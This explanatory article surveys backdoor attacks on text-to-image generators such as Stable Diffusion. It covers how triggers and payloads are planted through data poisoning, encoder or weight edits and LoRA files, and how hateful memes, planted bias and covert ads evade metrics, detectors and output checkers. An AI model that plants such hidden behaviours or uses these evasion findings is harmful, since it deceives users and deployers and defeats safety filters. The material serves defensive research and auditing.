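# Malicious payloads of image-generator backdoors: unsafe content, bias and covert advertising

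## How an image generator can be given a hidden behavior

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known family of generators that anyone can download, and most research on tampering with such models uses it. Most people cannot afford to train a generator from scratch, so they download a finished one, perhaps adapt it with their own pictures, and trust whoever uploaded it.

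An attacker can give an image generator a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and whatever the backdoored model then puts into the image is the payload. For example, the model might draw a cat for the prompt "a photo of a cat" but a bird if one letter o in the prompt is replaced with the Cyrillic o, which looks the same on screen. Without the trigger, the backdoored model should be hard to tell apart from the clean model, which is the same model before tampering. Researchers have demonstrated payloads that range from harmless test pictures to explicit or hateful images, slanted portrayals of groups of people, and brand logos.

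### From prompt to picture

When Stable Diffusion receives the prompt "a photo of a cat", its tokenizer first lower-cases the text, splits it into words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each piece with a number. Because the tokenizer works on character codes rather than shapes, a Latin o and a Cyrillic o become different numbers.

Next, the text encoder turns those numbers into an embedding, a grid with one row of values per token. This embedding will guide the image. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. Prompts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

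The denoiser produces the image from a grid of random noise. At each step it estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the program removes some of that noise. Cross-attention layers connect the denoiser to the text. They pass the text's embedding through a key matrix, which governs how strongly each region of the image responds to each token, and a value matrix, which governs what the region takes from that token. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version of this design behind Stable Diffusion. That version saves computation mainly by running the denoiser on a compressed form of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels in a single pass at the end.

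The denoiser learns its job by minimizing this loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the compressed form of a training picture and $c$ is the embedding of its caption. The training program draws a step number $t$ at random and noise $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution, then mixes the noise into $z$ to get $z_t$. A higher $t$ means more noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes the noisy picture, the step number and the caption and outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$. The term $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ is the squared distance between this estimate and the real noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over pictures, captions, noise and steps.

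This formula has no term for whether a caption is true. If the training data repeatedly pairs captions containing an odd character with pictures of birds, the denoiser lowers its loss by learning that the character means "bird". An attacker can therefore create a backdoor through ordinary training on caption-image pairs they picked.

### Where tampering can enter

An attacker can tamper with this chain through the training data, the text encoder, the denoiser's weights, or the code and add-on files around them.

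In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) put the backdoor in the text encoder. They made two copies of the encoder from Stable Diffusion v1.4, froze one as a teacher, and trained the other to match the teacher's embeddings for ordinary prompts. For prompts containing the trigger, they trained it to give the embedding that the teacher gives for a description chosen by the attacker. The unmodified denoiser then draws that description as if the user had typed it. The method needs English text but no pictures, and one backdoor took about 100 seconds to train on a single graphics card. Some backdoors replaced the whole scene, and others only added an attribute, such as a black-and-white look. With some prompts, the attack left parts of the original scene in place, and the added attributes sometimes failed to change the appearance of celebrities.

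In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) attacked the training data and the denoiser instead of the encoder. Their attack, BadT2I, uses data poisoning, which means planting chosen image-caption pairs in the data a model learns from. For the simplest payload, they pasted a small picture into the corner of training images and put the trigger in the captions. They used the standard loss above unchanged and added a second term to keep the model close to a frozen clean copy on ordinary captions.

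To make the model draw cats in place of dogs, the researchers took pictures of cats and rewrote the captions to say "dog", plus the trigger. Training on 250 pictures of cats and 250 of dogs was enough. The backdoored model also drew a kitten for "puppy", a word absent from the training captions, so it had learned something about the concept and not just a swap of two words. Another backdoor, which added a chosen picture to the corner of the image, worked in 88.5% to 98.8% of triggered images, depending on the picture. Object swaps worked 65.8% and 73% of the time, and style changes between 60.1% and 75.7%. The corner-picture backdoor also survived 10,000 further training steps on clean data, so a deployer (someone who takes a model from others and offers it to users) can't count on adapting the model to remove a backdoor.

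*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defense, also describes several later attacks. EvilEdit, from 2024, directly rewrites matrices in the cross-attention layers so that the trigger produces the same values there as the payload's description would. MasqLoRA hides the backdoor in a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that people load on top of a model, often to get a particular style or character. The base model contains no backdoor, so an auditor (someone who tests a model or its data for hidden behavior) who examines only the base model will find nothing wrong. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) splits the backdoor between a tampered encoder, which turns the trigger into an unusual embedding, and a tampered denoiser, which generates the payload when it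 receives that embedding.

The crudest way to give an image generator a hidden behavior is to change the code around the model. A script that secretly adds a character to the prompt, or replaces the whole prompt, could produce a payload on its own or trigger a backdoor in the weights. A programmer can read such a script, unlike a change spread over hundreds of millions of weights.

### Kinds of trigger

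The choice of trigger largely determines who will see the payload. Almost nobody types a Cyrillic o into an English prompt by accident. The same is true of the zero-width space that Zhai and colleagues used, which the encoder registers but the screen does not show. The attacker therefore has to get such characters into the prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a tool that offers to improve prompts, or post prompts online for others to copy. They also note that software could scan for non-Latin characters, but that the same scan would probably miss an emoji or an acronym. Rare strings such as "cf" are easier for people and software to spot.

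When the trigger is an ordinary word or phrase, the victim types it, but similar prompts can also set off the backdoor. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion", prompts with only some of those words also produced the payload. They had to train the model on fragments of the phrase, and on the phrase in the wrong position, to restrict the backdoor to prompts that began with the full phrase. Attackers can also narrow the trigger by requiring a combination of words. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists a version of EvilEdit in which "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, and some attacks that add demographic or political bias also use pairs of ordinary words.

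In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (February 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues replaced fixed trigger wording with a specific combination of subject, action, object and place, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. They edited the key and value matrices so that 11 wordings of the scene produced the payload, then tested 100 new wordings that GPT-5 had written. All 100 produced the payload in Stable Diffusion v1.5. A list of banned words is not much use against this attack because no single word is essential to the trigger.

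The boundary of such a trigger is blurry, though. The same team measured how often an incomplete version of the scene activated the backdoor, after training meant to prevent exactly that:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Place missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |

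On SDXL, a larger model from the same family, a user could quite easily set off the payload by accident with a prompt that is only similar to the trigger. This makes the backdoor easier to discover than one would expect from its perfect success rate.

Some attacks use no trigger, so the payload can appear for any prompt. For example, a tampered model can add logos to everyday scenes.

### Who could do it

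An insider at the company that trains a model may have access to the data, the weights and the code. The provider itself certainly has access, and it might want to add a payload for commercial or political reasons. Zhai and colleagues consider a related case, in which a company outsources training to a contractor who plants the backdoor.

People who share models, datasets or add-ons have less access but can still introduce a backdoor easily. Struppek and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, tampers with it, and distributes the result through a misleading web address or a malicious code repository. Many pipelines use a ready-made text encoder, so this attacker may not need to supply a whole generator.

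Someone who plants images on the web is in the weakest position. They can put pictures and captions where a company's scraper may collect them, but they don't control the filtering or the training. The BadT2I results don't transfer to this attacker, since Zhai and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the training process. When the researchers dropped their second loss term and relied on poisoned pairs alone, the backdoor was weaker and the ordinary images were worse. Even then, they chose what share of the data to poison, which someone planting images on the web cannot do.

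### Three measures and what they miss

Attack success rate is the share of triggered generations that contain the payload. Software usually counts these. Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for each kind of backdoor, so the classifier's errors affect the rate. Results also vary a good deal between laboratories. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested Personalization, a 2024 attack that teaches a model its payload from a few pictures, and measured a 74.5% success rate on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Chen, Jeong and colleagues measured 92% for the same attack and model in *Tuning Just Enough* (2026).

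Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure how often real users will encounter the trigger or whether they would notice the payload. It also doesn't account for the base rate, which is how often the clean model produces the same feature. The base rate hardly matters when the payload is a bird in place of a cat, but it matters a great deal when the payload is something like a smile or a skin tone.

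The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP converts both into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Researchers compare triggered images with the payload's description to see whether the attack works, and untriggered images with their own prompts to see whether the model still works normally. They usually average the second score over a broad mix of captions. Chen and Zhu (2026) found in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* that this average can hide serious damage. They gave a Stable Diffusion v1.4 encoder a Rickrolling backdoor with a black-and-white payload, then asked for black-and-white photos without the trigger. The model often produced color images. On prompts like these, the score fell by as much as 0.10, about a third, but it barely changed on matched prompts that did not mention the style. A backdoor with a dog as its payload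 caused no significant drop of this kind, so checking for the drop would not reveal every backdoor.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the formula compares the two clouds of points:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

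The $\mu$ terms are the averages of the real and generated clouds, the $\Sigma$ terms are their covariances (how the points spread), and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID means the generated images are closer to real ones. This research uses FID to check untriggered images, so it does not measure the payload. It can even improve after an attack, as when one BadT2I object swap lowered it from 12.97 to 12.75. Comparing FID between papers is close to meaningless. Struppek and colleagues measured 17.05 for the clean Stable Diffusion v1.4, while Zhai and colleagues measured 12.97 for the same model, though both used 10,000 captions from the same collection. That gap is almost nine times the largest change that any BadT2I backdoor caused.

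### Whether older attacks carry over to newer models

*Rickrolling the Artist* and BadT2I both used Stable Diffusion v1.4, and v1.5 remains a standard test model in 2026. These versions have one text encoder, while SDXL has two and Stable Diffusion 3 has three: two versions of CLIP (CLIP-L and CLIP-G) and a much larger language model, T5-XXL. Qwen-Image, another recent generator, takes its embeddings from a model that handles both text and images, according to *DiTailed* (2026). Stable Diffusion 3 also minimizes a slightly different loss from the one given earlier. According to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), it uses rectified flow, which trains the model along straight paths between noise and picture. The model still learns from pairs of pictures and captions, and the basic weakness remains.

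Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has three encoders feeding one denoiser, so if an attacker corrupts only one, the clean ones might override its effect. In March 2026, Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested this by applying the Rickrolling method to every combination of encoders and looking for the smallest set that worked about as well as all three. They then repeated the attack using adapters with at most about 0.2% as many parameters as the encoders.

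| Payload | Encoders the attacker must change | Success with full retraining | Success with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different scene | All three | 97.8% | 99% |
| A different object | CLIP-G only | 100% | 99% |
| A different style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% | 100% |
| A different action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 77% |

Extra encoders therefore protect against some payloads but hardly at all against others. Replacing a whole scene requires corrupting all three encoders, and the success rate was 70% when only the two CLIP encoders were corrupted. Swapping one object for another requires only one corrupted file.

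The same team also ran three older object-swap attacks on both Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, with one target object. Rickrolling went from 99% on v1.5 to 98% on SDXL, EvilEdit from 100% to 46%, and Personalization from 92% to 6%. EvilEdit and Personalization more likely fell because they were fitted to the older model than because newer designs resist attacks on the denoiser. The meaning-based attack also edits SDXL's cross-attention matrices, and it averaged 99.6% over five pairs of trigger and payload. An attack copied from an old paper may well fail on a new generator, but an attacker willing to rework it could still succeed.

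## What counts as a payload and what it means to notice one

A sad face or a branded T-shirt is harder to classify as a payload than a bird in place of a cat. Clean models draw sad faces and branded T-shirts too, and a user who asks for "a student reading" hasn't said how the student should feel.

From here on, a payload counts as malicious if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone chose it.
2. A person who relies on the model did not ask for it, and nobody clearly told them about it.
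3. The tampered model produces it at a different rate from the clean model when both receive the same prompt.

The condition about rates requires a comparison and not just a count. For a feature $f$ and a prompt $q$, the difference is

$$\Delta(f,q)=P_{\text{tampered}}(f\mid q)-P_{\text{clean}}(f\mid q)$$

Each $P$ is the share of images that show the feature over many runs of the prompt, so $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the base rate. For example, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, gave SDXL a backdoor that makes Chinese people look old when the prompt also mentions eating. The tampered model drew an old person in 68.8% of images and the clean model in 43.9%, so the backdoor accounts for only about 25 percentage points.

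The definition leaves out harm and motive. Naseh and colleagues point out that someone could use their technique to make images of some professions more representative. A hidden change of that kind would meet all three conditions, though it would be unfair to call the person who made it malicious. But an auditor can measure rates and check what a provider has told its users, and can't tell from an image why someone made the change.

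### Cases near the boundary

Image generators produce many stereotypes without any tampering. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. Every image showed what appeared to be a young white man in Western business clothes. DALL-E 3 expands short prompts before generating an image, and the researchers could read the expanded versions. These mentioned details such as a tailored suit and a city skyline but not age, gender or ethnicity, so the image model itself must have supplied those.

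A stereotype like this can do harm, but if nobody planted it, it is part of the base rate and not a payload. A company that knows about the stereotype and leaves it in place bears some responsibility, but it hasn't tampered with anything. Stereotypes also help an attacker hide a planted bias, because an auditor who finds skewed images has good reason to suspect the training data first.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an untampered model to produce content its maker tried to block. The user chose that content and the deployer never agreed to it, so it resembles a payload. However, a clean copy of the model would respond to a jailbreak in the same way, whereas it would not produce a backdoor's payload when given the secret trigger. An auditor who has the suspicious prompt and a clean copy can therefore tell the two apart.

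Some people openly change what a model draws. Openjourney, for example, is a version of Stable Diffusion trained on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator. It deliberately departs from the original model's base rates, but people download it for that look.

Hidden prompt rewriting is the most awkward case. In February 2024, people noticed that Google's Gemini chatbot was drawing multiracial Nazis and medieval British kings with historically implausible ancestry. According to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to a user's prompt before passing it to the image model. OpenAI had introduced a similar technique in July 2022, also hidden from users. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* blamed rewritten prompts too, but defended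 the general practice because a provider with users all over the world often doesn't know what kind of people they expect to see, and the training data favors some groups over others.

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for prompts where a range makes no sense. He did not mention rewritten prompts there.

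If Ars Technica and Platformer were right about the mechanism, the added variety meets all three conditions. Google chose it, users did not see the extra words, and the images presumably differed from what the underlying model, Imagen 2, would have drawn from the original prompts, though outsiders had no version without the additions to compare. Nobody intended the multiracial Nazis. So a provider can create something very like a payload with decent intentions and without changing the model's weights.

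How easily users notice a payload depends partly on what they can see. DALL-E 3 expanded "a group of rich people" into a prompt that began with "a diverse group", but added nothing similar for "rich people", so the words "a group of" worked a bit like a trigger. Baum and Villasenor could spot this by reading the expanded prompts, which is much easier than working it out from pictures.

### When advertising is covert

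ChatGPT now shows ads to people who ask it for pictures. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans (OpenAI, 2026). By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In November, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) described a new format in which an ad appears under the headline "Here's an ad while we create your image" and disappears once the image is ready.

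The visual ads in ChatGPT aren't malicious payloads, because they carry a label and stay outside the picture. This holds even though advertisers chose them and users didn't ask for them. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to keep the ads separate from the image. A user can check the label at a glance, but checking that advertisers have no influence on the picture itself would be much harder, because it would take many images and an ad-free version of the system for comparison.

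*BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) imagines the opposite arrangement, in which the provider is itself the attacker. A fast-food company offers a technology company more advertising revenue if its branding appears whenever a prompt contains the word "burger". The technology company blends the branding into the scene to avoid a backlash. This scenario meets all three conditions.

Such a deal would probably also break advertising law. Under guidance from the FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, an ad is deceptive if consumers can't readily identify it as one. The reasoning is that people may trust a message less, or ignore it, if they know it is an ad. The agency has challenged formats such as direct-mail ads disguised as book reviews and paid endorsements presented as independent opinions (policy statement, Federal Register, 2016). In *The Luring Test*, a 2023 post, FTC staff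 wrote that generative AI output should clearly separate organic from paid content.

In 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy about hidden steering of AI output more generally. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, a company would be deceiving consumers if it promised its best answer while secretly adjusting the output to serve another goal. The draft treats ordinary errors differently. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for the overall behavior of a generative model. The objection is even stronger for pictures, because an imaginary boy has no correct brand of T-shirt. Comparing a model with its base rate avoids this problem because it doesn't require a correct answer.

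The European Union has similar rules. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires businesses to disclose their commercial intent when the context doesn't make it obvious and leaving it out is likely to affect a consumer's decisions. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and say on whose behalf they are shown.

Advertising in a generated image is covert if someone with a commercial interest arranged it and neither the image nor the product around it makes this clear to the user. A sentence deep in the terms of service would not be enough. These rules are about commerce, so a political slant could be just as hidden without breaking them.

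### Users who are victims and users who know the trigger

In the burger scenario the user is the victim. They type an ordinary prompt, get something they didn't ask for, and may complain if they notice.

A user can also know the trigger and want the payload. Suppose a deployer offers a model after concept erasure, an edit to its weights meant to stop it from depicting a chosen thing, such as nudity. An attacker may have hidden a trigger that brings the content back. The user who types the trigger gets what they wanted, but the deployer wrongly believes the model is safe, and the images may harm the people they depict. The condition about disclosure therefore covers anyone who relies on the model, not just the person typing.

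Complaints are useful only when the user is a victim, because someone who wants the payload has good reason not to report it. When the user wants the payload, the deployer has to examine the model or monitor its output, for example with an output checker, a classifier that blocks unsafe images after the model generates them. Output checkers don't help against most slanted or commercial payloads, because it would be unreasonable to block every image of a red tie or T-shirt.

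### Two ways to measure how noticeable a payload is

A payload can contradict the prompt or fill in a detail the prompt left open. A cartoon villain in place of a requested landscape contradicts the prompt. Naseh and colleagues got a bald president in a red tie from the prompt "a president writing a letter", which fits the prompt because it left the president's appearance open.

Noticing also depends on whether one image is enough or whether the viewer must compare many. Here are examples of the main kinds of payload:

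| Payload | Relation to the prompt | Images needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A preset cartoon replaces the whole scene | Contradicts it | One |
| A harmless prompt produces a hateful meme | Contradicts it | One, if the viewer recognizes the meme |
| A secret trigger brings back erased explicit content | Contradicts the visible prompt, but gives the user what they want | One, for anyone who sees the output |
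| A doctor who is reading has dark skin | Fills a gap | Several |
| A president who is writing is bald and wears a red tie | Fills a gap | Several |
| A student who is reading looks sad | Fills a gap | Several |
| A boy who is eating wears a Nike T-shirt | Fills a gap | One to see the logo, several to suspect a pattern |

A viewer can see a feature without noticing that it is a payload. Anyone can see the logo on the T-shirt, but boys do wear Nike T-shirts, and a single picture gives no reason to think that somebody planted this one.

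Whether an image contradicts its prompt can also depend on what the viewer knows. One prompt that led to complaints about Gemini's images asked for "a 1943 German Soldier" without mentioning ethnicity, so a soldier of any ethnicity was consistent with its wording. People objected because they knew the history, and someone who didn't know it might have noticed nothing.

The number of images needed depends on how far the tampered model departs from the base rate. Suppose the tampered model shows a trait at rate $p_1$ and the clean model at rate $p_0$. After $n$ images, of which $k$ show the trait, the odds that the model is the tampered one become

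$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

In Naseh and colleagues' tests on varied prompts, a backdoor raised the share of dark-skinned doctors from 18.2% to 80.8%. At those rates, it takes about five images on average to raise the odds of tampering a hundredfold. The backdoor for old Chinese people takes about 37 because its base rate is high. If a clean model would draw a certain cartoon less than once in 10,000 images and the tampered model draws it nearly every time, one such image is overwhelming evidence of tampering.

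Real users would do much worse than this, because the calculation assumes that they know both rates, which words matter and which trait to look for. Their conclusion also depends on how suspicious they were to begin with. Someone who thinks that one model in a thousand has a backdoor would still put the chance at only about 9% after seeing evidence that raised the odds a hundredfold.

Naseh and colleagues try to make their payloads hard to notice in two ways. They keep the image faithful to the prompt, reasoning that users who get what they asked for tend to overlook the rest, and they want the trait to be missing a good part of the time. The images did stay faithful, at least by automatic measures. For prompts with both "doctor" and "reading", the CLIP score was 20.1 for the tampered model and 20.2 for the clean one, so a deployer who checked only how well images match prompts would see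 practically no difference.

The attack was less successful at keeping the chosen trait from appearing every time. For the simple prompt "a photo of a doctor reading a book", all 1,000 images contained it. A user who ran that prompt ten times would have a fair chance of noticing something odd, but might well put it down to ordinary bias.

Detection software has similar trouble with payloads that leave most of the scene unchanged. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* tested three detectors on 3,000 prompts, 60 of which contained a trigger. It reported F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggers that the detector catches. The scores ranged from 87% to 98% when the payload was a preset image. When it was a Van Gogh style, they fell to between 14% and 17%, too low to be much use, though above the roughly 4% that flagging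 every prompt would have scored.

One of these detectors, UFID, makes 15 variations of a prompt and measures how similar the resulting images are. A preset image is easy to detect this way because it recurs across the variations. A Van Gogh style can escape detection because the subjects of the images still vary normally, but a person could see the style in a single image. Human viewers and detectors can therefore miss different payloads.

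### Backdoors outside the laboratory

Naseh and colleagues, Vice and colleagues and the teams behind the earlier attacks all studied models they had tampered with themselves. Their experiments show that the attacks work, but not how often anyone uses them against models the public relies on. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an attacker, since Naseh and colleagues put the cost of the training examples for one of their backdoors at roughly $13 to $18.

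The Gemini episode involved hidden steering in a popular product. It wasn't a backdoor, but it suggests how people might discover a backdoor's payload. Users noticed the problem within weeks because the pictures contradicted well-known history and other people could try similar prompts. Even then, outsiders had to guess at the mechanism. Part of Ars Technica's evidence was a description that someone on X claimed to have extracted from Gemini.

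A payload that fills in a detail the prompt left open would be much less likely to cause an outcry. A user who asks for a president and gets one in a red tie has nothing to complain about. Naseh and colleagues list the provider planting the payload as one possibility. In that case, the provider also controls the weights and records that outsiders would need to prove it.

A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that backdoored generators are rare. It would be stronger evidence against crude payloads with common triggers in widely used models, because many people would see those and could tell at once that something was wrong.

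## Unsafe images shown to people who did not ask for them

A user who types a harmless prompt and gets a hateful, explicit or violent picture knows at once that something went wrong, while a subtler payload, such as a red tie added to the picture, can go unnoticed for a long time. But the deployer finds out about the unsafe picture only if someone enters the trigger during testing, software catches the picture before it reaches the user, or a user complains.

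### Hateful memes from harmless prompts

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, built backdoors whose payload is a hateful meme, a recurring picture used to insult a group. In their scenario, the attacker targets a particular community by picking a harmless prompt that its members are likely to type. For a meme aimed at Jewish people, that might be a prompt about religious clothing. The attacker fine-tunes a public model on versions of the meme captioned with that prompt, then uploads the model for others to download or delivers it to a company that hired them to do the training. Once the company puts the model online, the victims trigger the backdoor themselves by typing the prompt.

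The researchers tested four memes, including Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that far-right groups adopted as a symbol, and the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature. They paired the memes with prompts about cats and dogs rather than prompts that the memes' targets would type, because a working example would be easy to misuse. Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion v2.

To measure success, the team generated 100 images from the target prompt and compared each one with the meme. They used BLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers much as CLIP does, and averaged the results:

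$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos\big(E(i_k),E(i_t)\big)$$

Here $i_k$ is one of the $m$ generated images, $i_t$ is the meme, and $E$ gives the list of numbers that BLIP produces for an image. A higher score means a closer resemblance to the meme.

After being fine-tuned on 20 poisoned images, the model drew close likenesses of all four memes. Five images were enough for the Happy Merchant, which scored 77.3%. With five images of Pepe, the score was only 52.9%, and the model still drew some real cats.

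A similarity score in the fifties is little evidence of resemblance, because the clean model's pictures of cats scored about 60% against its pictures of trucks on the same kind of comparison. The score is also an average, so we can't tell from it in how many of the 100 images a person would recognize the meme. Nobody from the targeted groups judged the pictures, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

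In the basic attack, the 20 pictures were the entire fine-tuning set, and the attacker controlled the training. The experiment doesn't test the much harder attack of slipping 20 memes into the billions of pictures that a company collects from the web.

The attack was fairly robust within its own scenario. It scored between 80.5% and 82.1% across three phrasings of the target prompt, and between 79.7% and 82.4% across three versions of Stable Diffusion. The team also made a model draw naked women in response to a harmless animal prompt, but showed only sample images and gave no success rate.

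In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about a children's learning tool that produces violent pictures. Their attack also uses everyday words as triggers, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time with ten poisoned samples. The target images they show are harmless, such as a solid color and a chessboard. They demonstrate that an attacker can tie a common word to a fixed picture, which is the main thing the children's scenario requires, but this is weaker evidence about violent payloads.

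### How the payload spreads to related prompts

The basic meme attack is easier to catch because it also affects prompts it did not target. A model trained to draw the Happy Merchant when asked for cats also drew it when asked for dogs, trucks and airplanes.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the payload spreads further between subjects that the model represents in similar ways. To test this, they used the clean model to generate 100 pictures for each of two prompts and averaged the BLIP similarity over every pair of pictures. Trucks were the least similar to cats, and dogs were the most affected of the other subjects. In general, the more similar a subject was to the target, the more its pictures resembled the meme. This trend is based on only four subjects, but it held with either cats or dogs as the target.

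This fits a result from Zhai and colleagues, whose backdoored model drew a kitten for "puppy", a word they had never trained it on. Fine-tuning changes weights that all prompts share, and the model processes prompts with similar embeddings in similar ways. Training on a few pictures with one caption can therefore change what the model draws for many other captions.

Fine-tuning on 20 Happy Merchant images worsened the model's FID from 40.4 to 91.9, measured on images generated for 2,000 captions from a standard collection. A deployer with a clean copy for comparison could hardly miss the difference.

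Attackers can hide most of this damage, though. The researchers added an ordinary picture of a related subject, with an accurate caption, to the fine-tuning set, which trains the model to keep that subject separate from the target. Adding one picture of a dog lowered the FID from 91.9 to 49.4, removing about 83% of the rise. The model again drew normal dogs, trucks and airplanes, but still drew the meme for cats.

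The correction weakened the payload slightly. Similarity to the Happy Merchant fell by 5.4 points for cats and 10.9 points for dogs. Small changes in this score can matter a lot, since 10.9 points was the difference between a meme and an ordinary dog.

For the other three memes, the corrected models had FIDs between 40.4 and 42.6. One was only 0.03 above the clean model's, so a deployer could not detect the attack on that model from its FID. The attack did even less damage when the target prompt already described something like the meme. With such prompts, five poisoned images and one corrective image kept the FID within about 1.5 points of the clean model's for all four memes. But the attacker can then no longer freely choose a prompt that suits a particular community, which was the point of the scenario.

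When the team used ten pictures of a cartoon car for the correction instead of one picture of a dog, the model still drew the meme for dogs, with a similarity of 80.2%. The team also admits that some side effects may remain even after a good correction, because nobody can list every related prompt in advance. These side effects give auditors a chance to find the payload without knowing the exact trigger. Auditors who are worried about one subject should therefore test related subjects too.

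Further training did little to remove the backdoor. After the team fine-tuned a backdoored model on ten pictures of an unrelated subject, the target prompt still produced images with over 75% similarity to the Happy Merchant. Ten pictures is a mild test, but Zhai and colleagues' corner-picture backdoor persisted through much more training.

### Why a meme can pass where nudity would not

The output checker is the safeguard most likely to help here, because it examines every image and doesn't depend on the trigger. But Stable Diffusion's built-in checker was made mainly to detect sexual content. It checks for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "porn", according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

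Wu and colleagues report that this checker rated Pepe the Frog safe. They also cite an earlier test of a classifier that was over 90% accurate on unsafe images in general (sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political) but 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. Both results date from 2023 or earlier and are mostly of historical interest now, but the reason for them still applies.

A meme's hateful meaning comes from how people have used it, whereas nudity is visible in the picture itself. Someone who has never come across Pepe the Frog sees a cartoon frog, and a checker that blocked all cartoon frogs would block harmless images too. *Beyond Hate* (2026) adds that a meme's harm often comes from the combination of picture and text, so a classifier that processes them separately can miss it.

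*UnsafeBench* tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images. The best F1 score was 0.847 for sexual content but only 0.533 for hateful content. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, missed 14.4% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones in the same category. Q16, a small open classifier, missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. Both passed 58 hateful images as safe, including the Happy Merchant, the meme easiest to plant.

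A newer test comes from Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*. They gave 15 systems 39 images that plainly showed hate symbols, including swastikas and the Happy Merchant. Here are some of the results:

| System | Hate-symbol images flagged |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.6% |
| Microsoft's image moderation service | 12.8% |
| Google SafeSearch | 15.4% |
| Stable Diffusion's output checker | 23.1% |
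| Microsoft's multimodal moderation service | 43.6% |
| GPT-4V | 53.8% |
| Q16 | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2 | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% |

Most of the dedicated filters did badly. OpenAI's service flagged only one of the 39 images, though it offered the researchers no explicit hate category. The best general-purpose models did far better, presumably because they had learned what the symbols meant. But all 39 images were hateful, so a system that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. That matters because GPT-4V raised many false alarms in the 2024 test, and a deployer can't use a checker that blocks two-fifths of harmless pictures.

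Qu and colleagues also hid the symbols inside ordinary scenes as optical illusions. Q16 flagged 24.5% of these images and GPT-4o only 3.2%. Blurring the images and adjusting their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate to about 70%, so a deployer who knew about the trick could partly counter it. An attacker could use an illusion as a payload, but some victims would miss it too, since human annotators needed a hint or an altered view, such as a blurred copy, to see about a third of the hidden messages.

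All of these systems are old by the standards of late 2026. Deployers could choose one of the newer guard models that *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares, such as Llama Guard 4, which examine a picture and its accompanying text together. The 2025 results don't show how well these newer models recognize hate symbols. Deployers would do best to test their own checkers on known memes and on harmless pictures that look similar. Wu and colleagues recommend that deployers also keep adding new memes to their checks, since a list of old ones won't catch new symbols.

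### A mark in the guiding image

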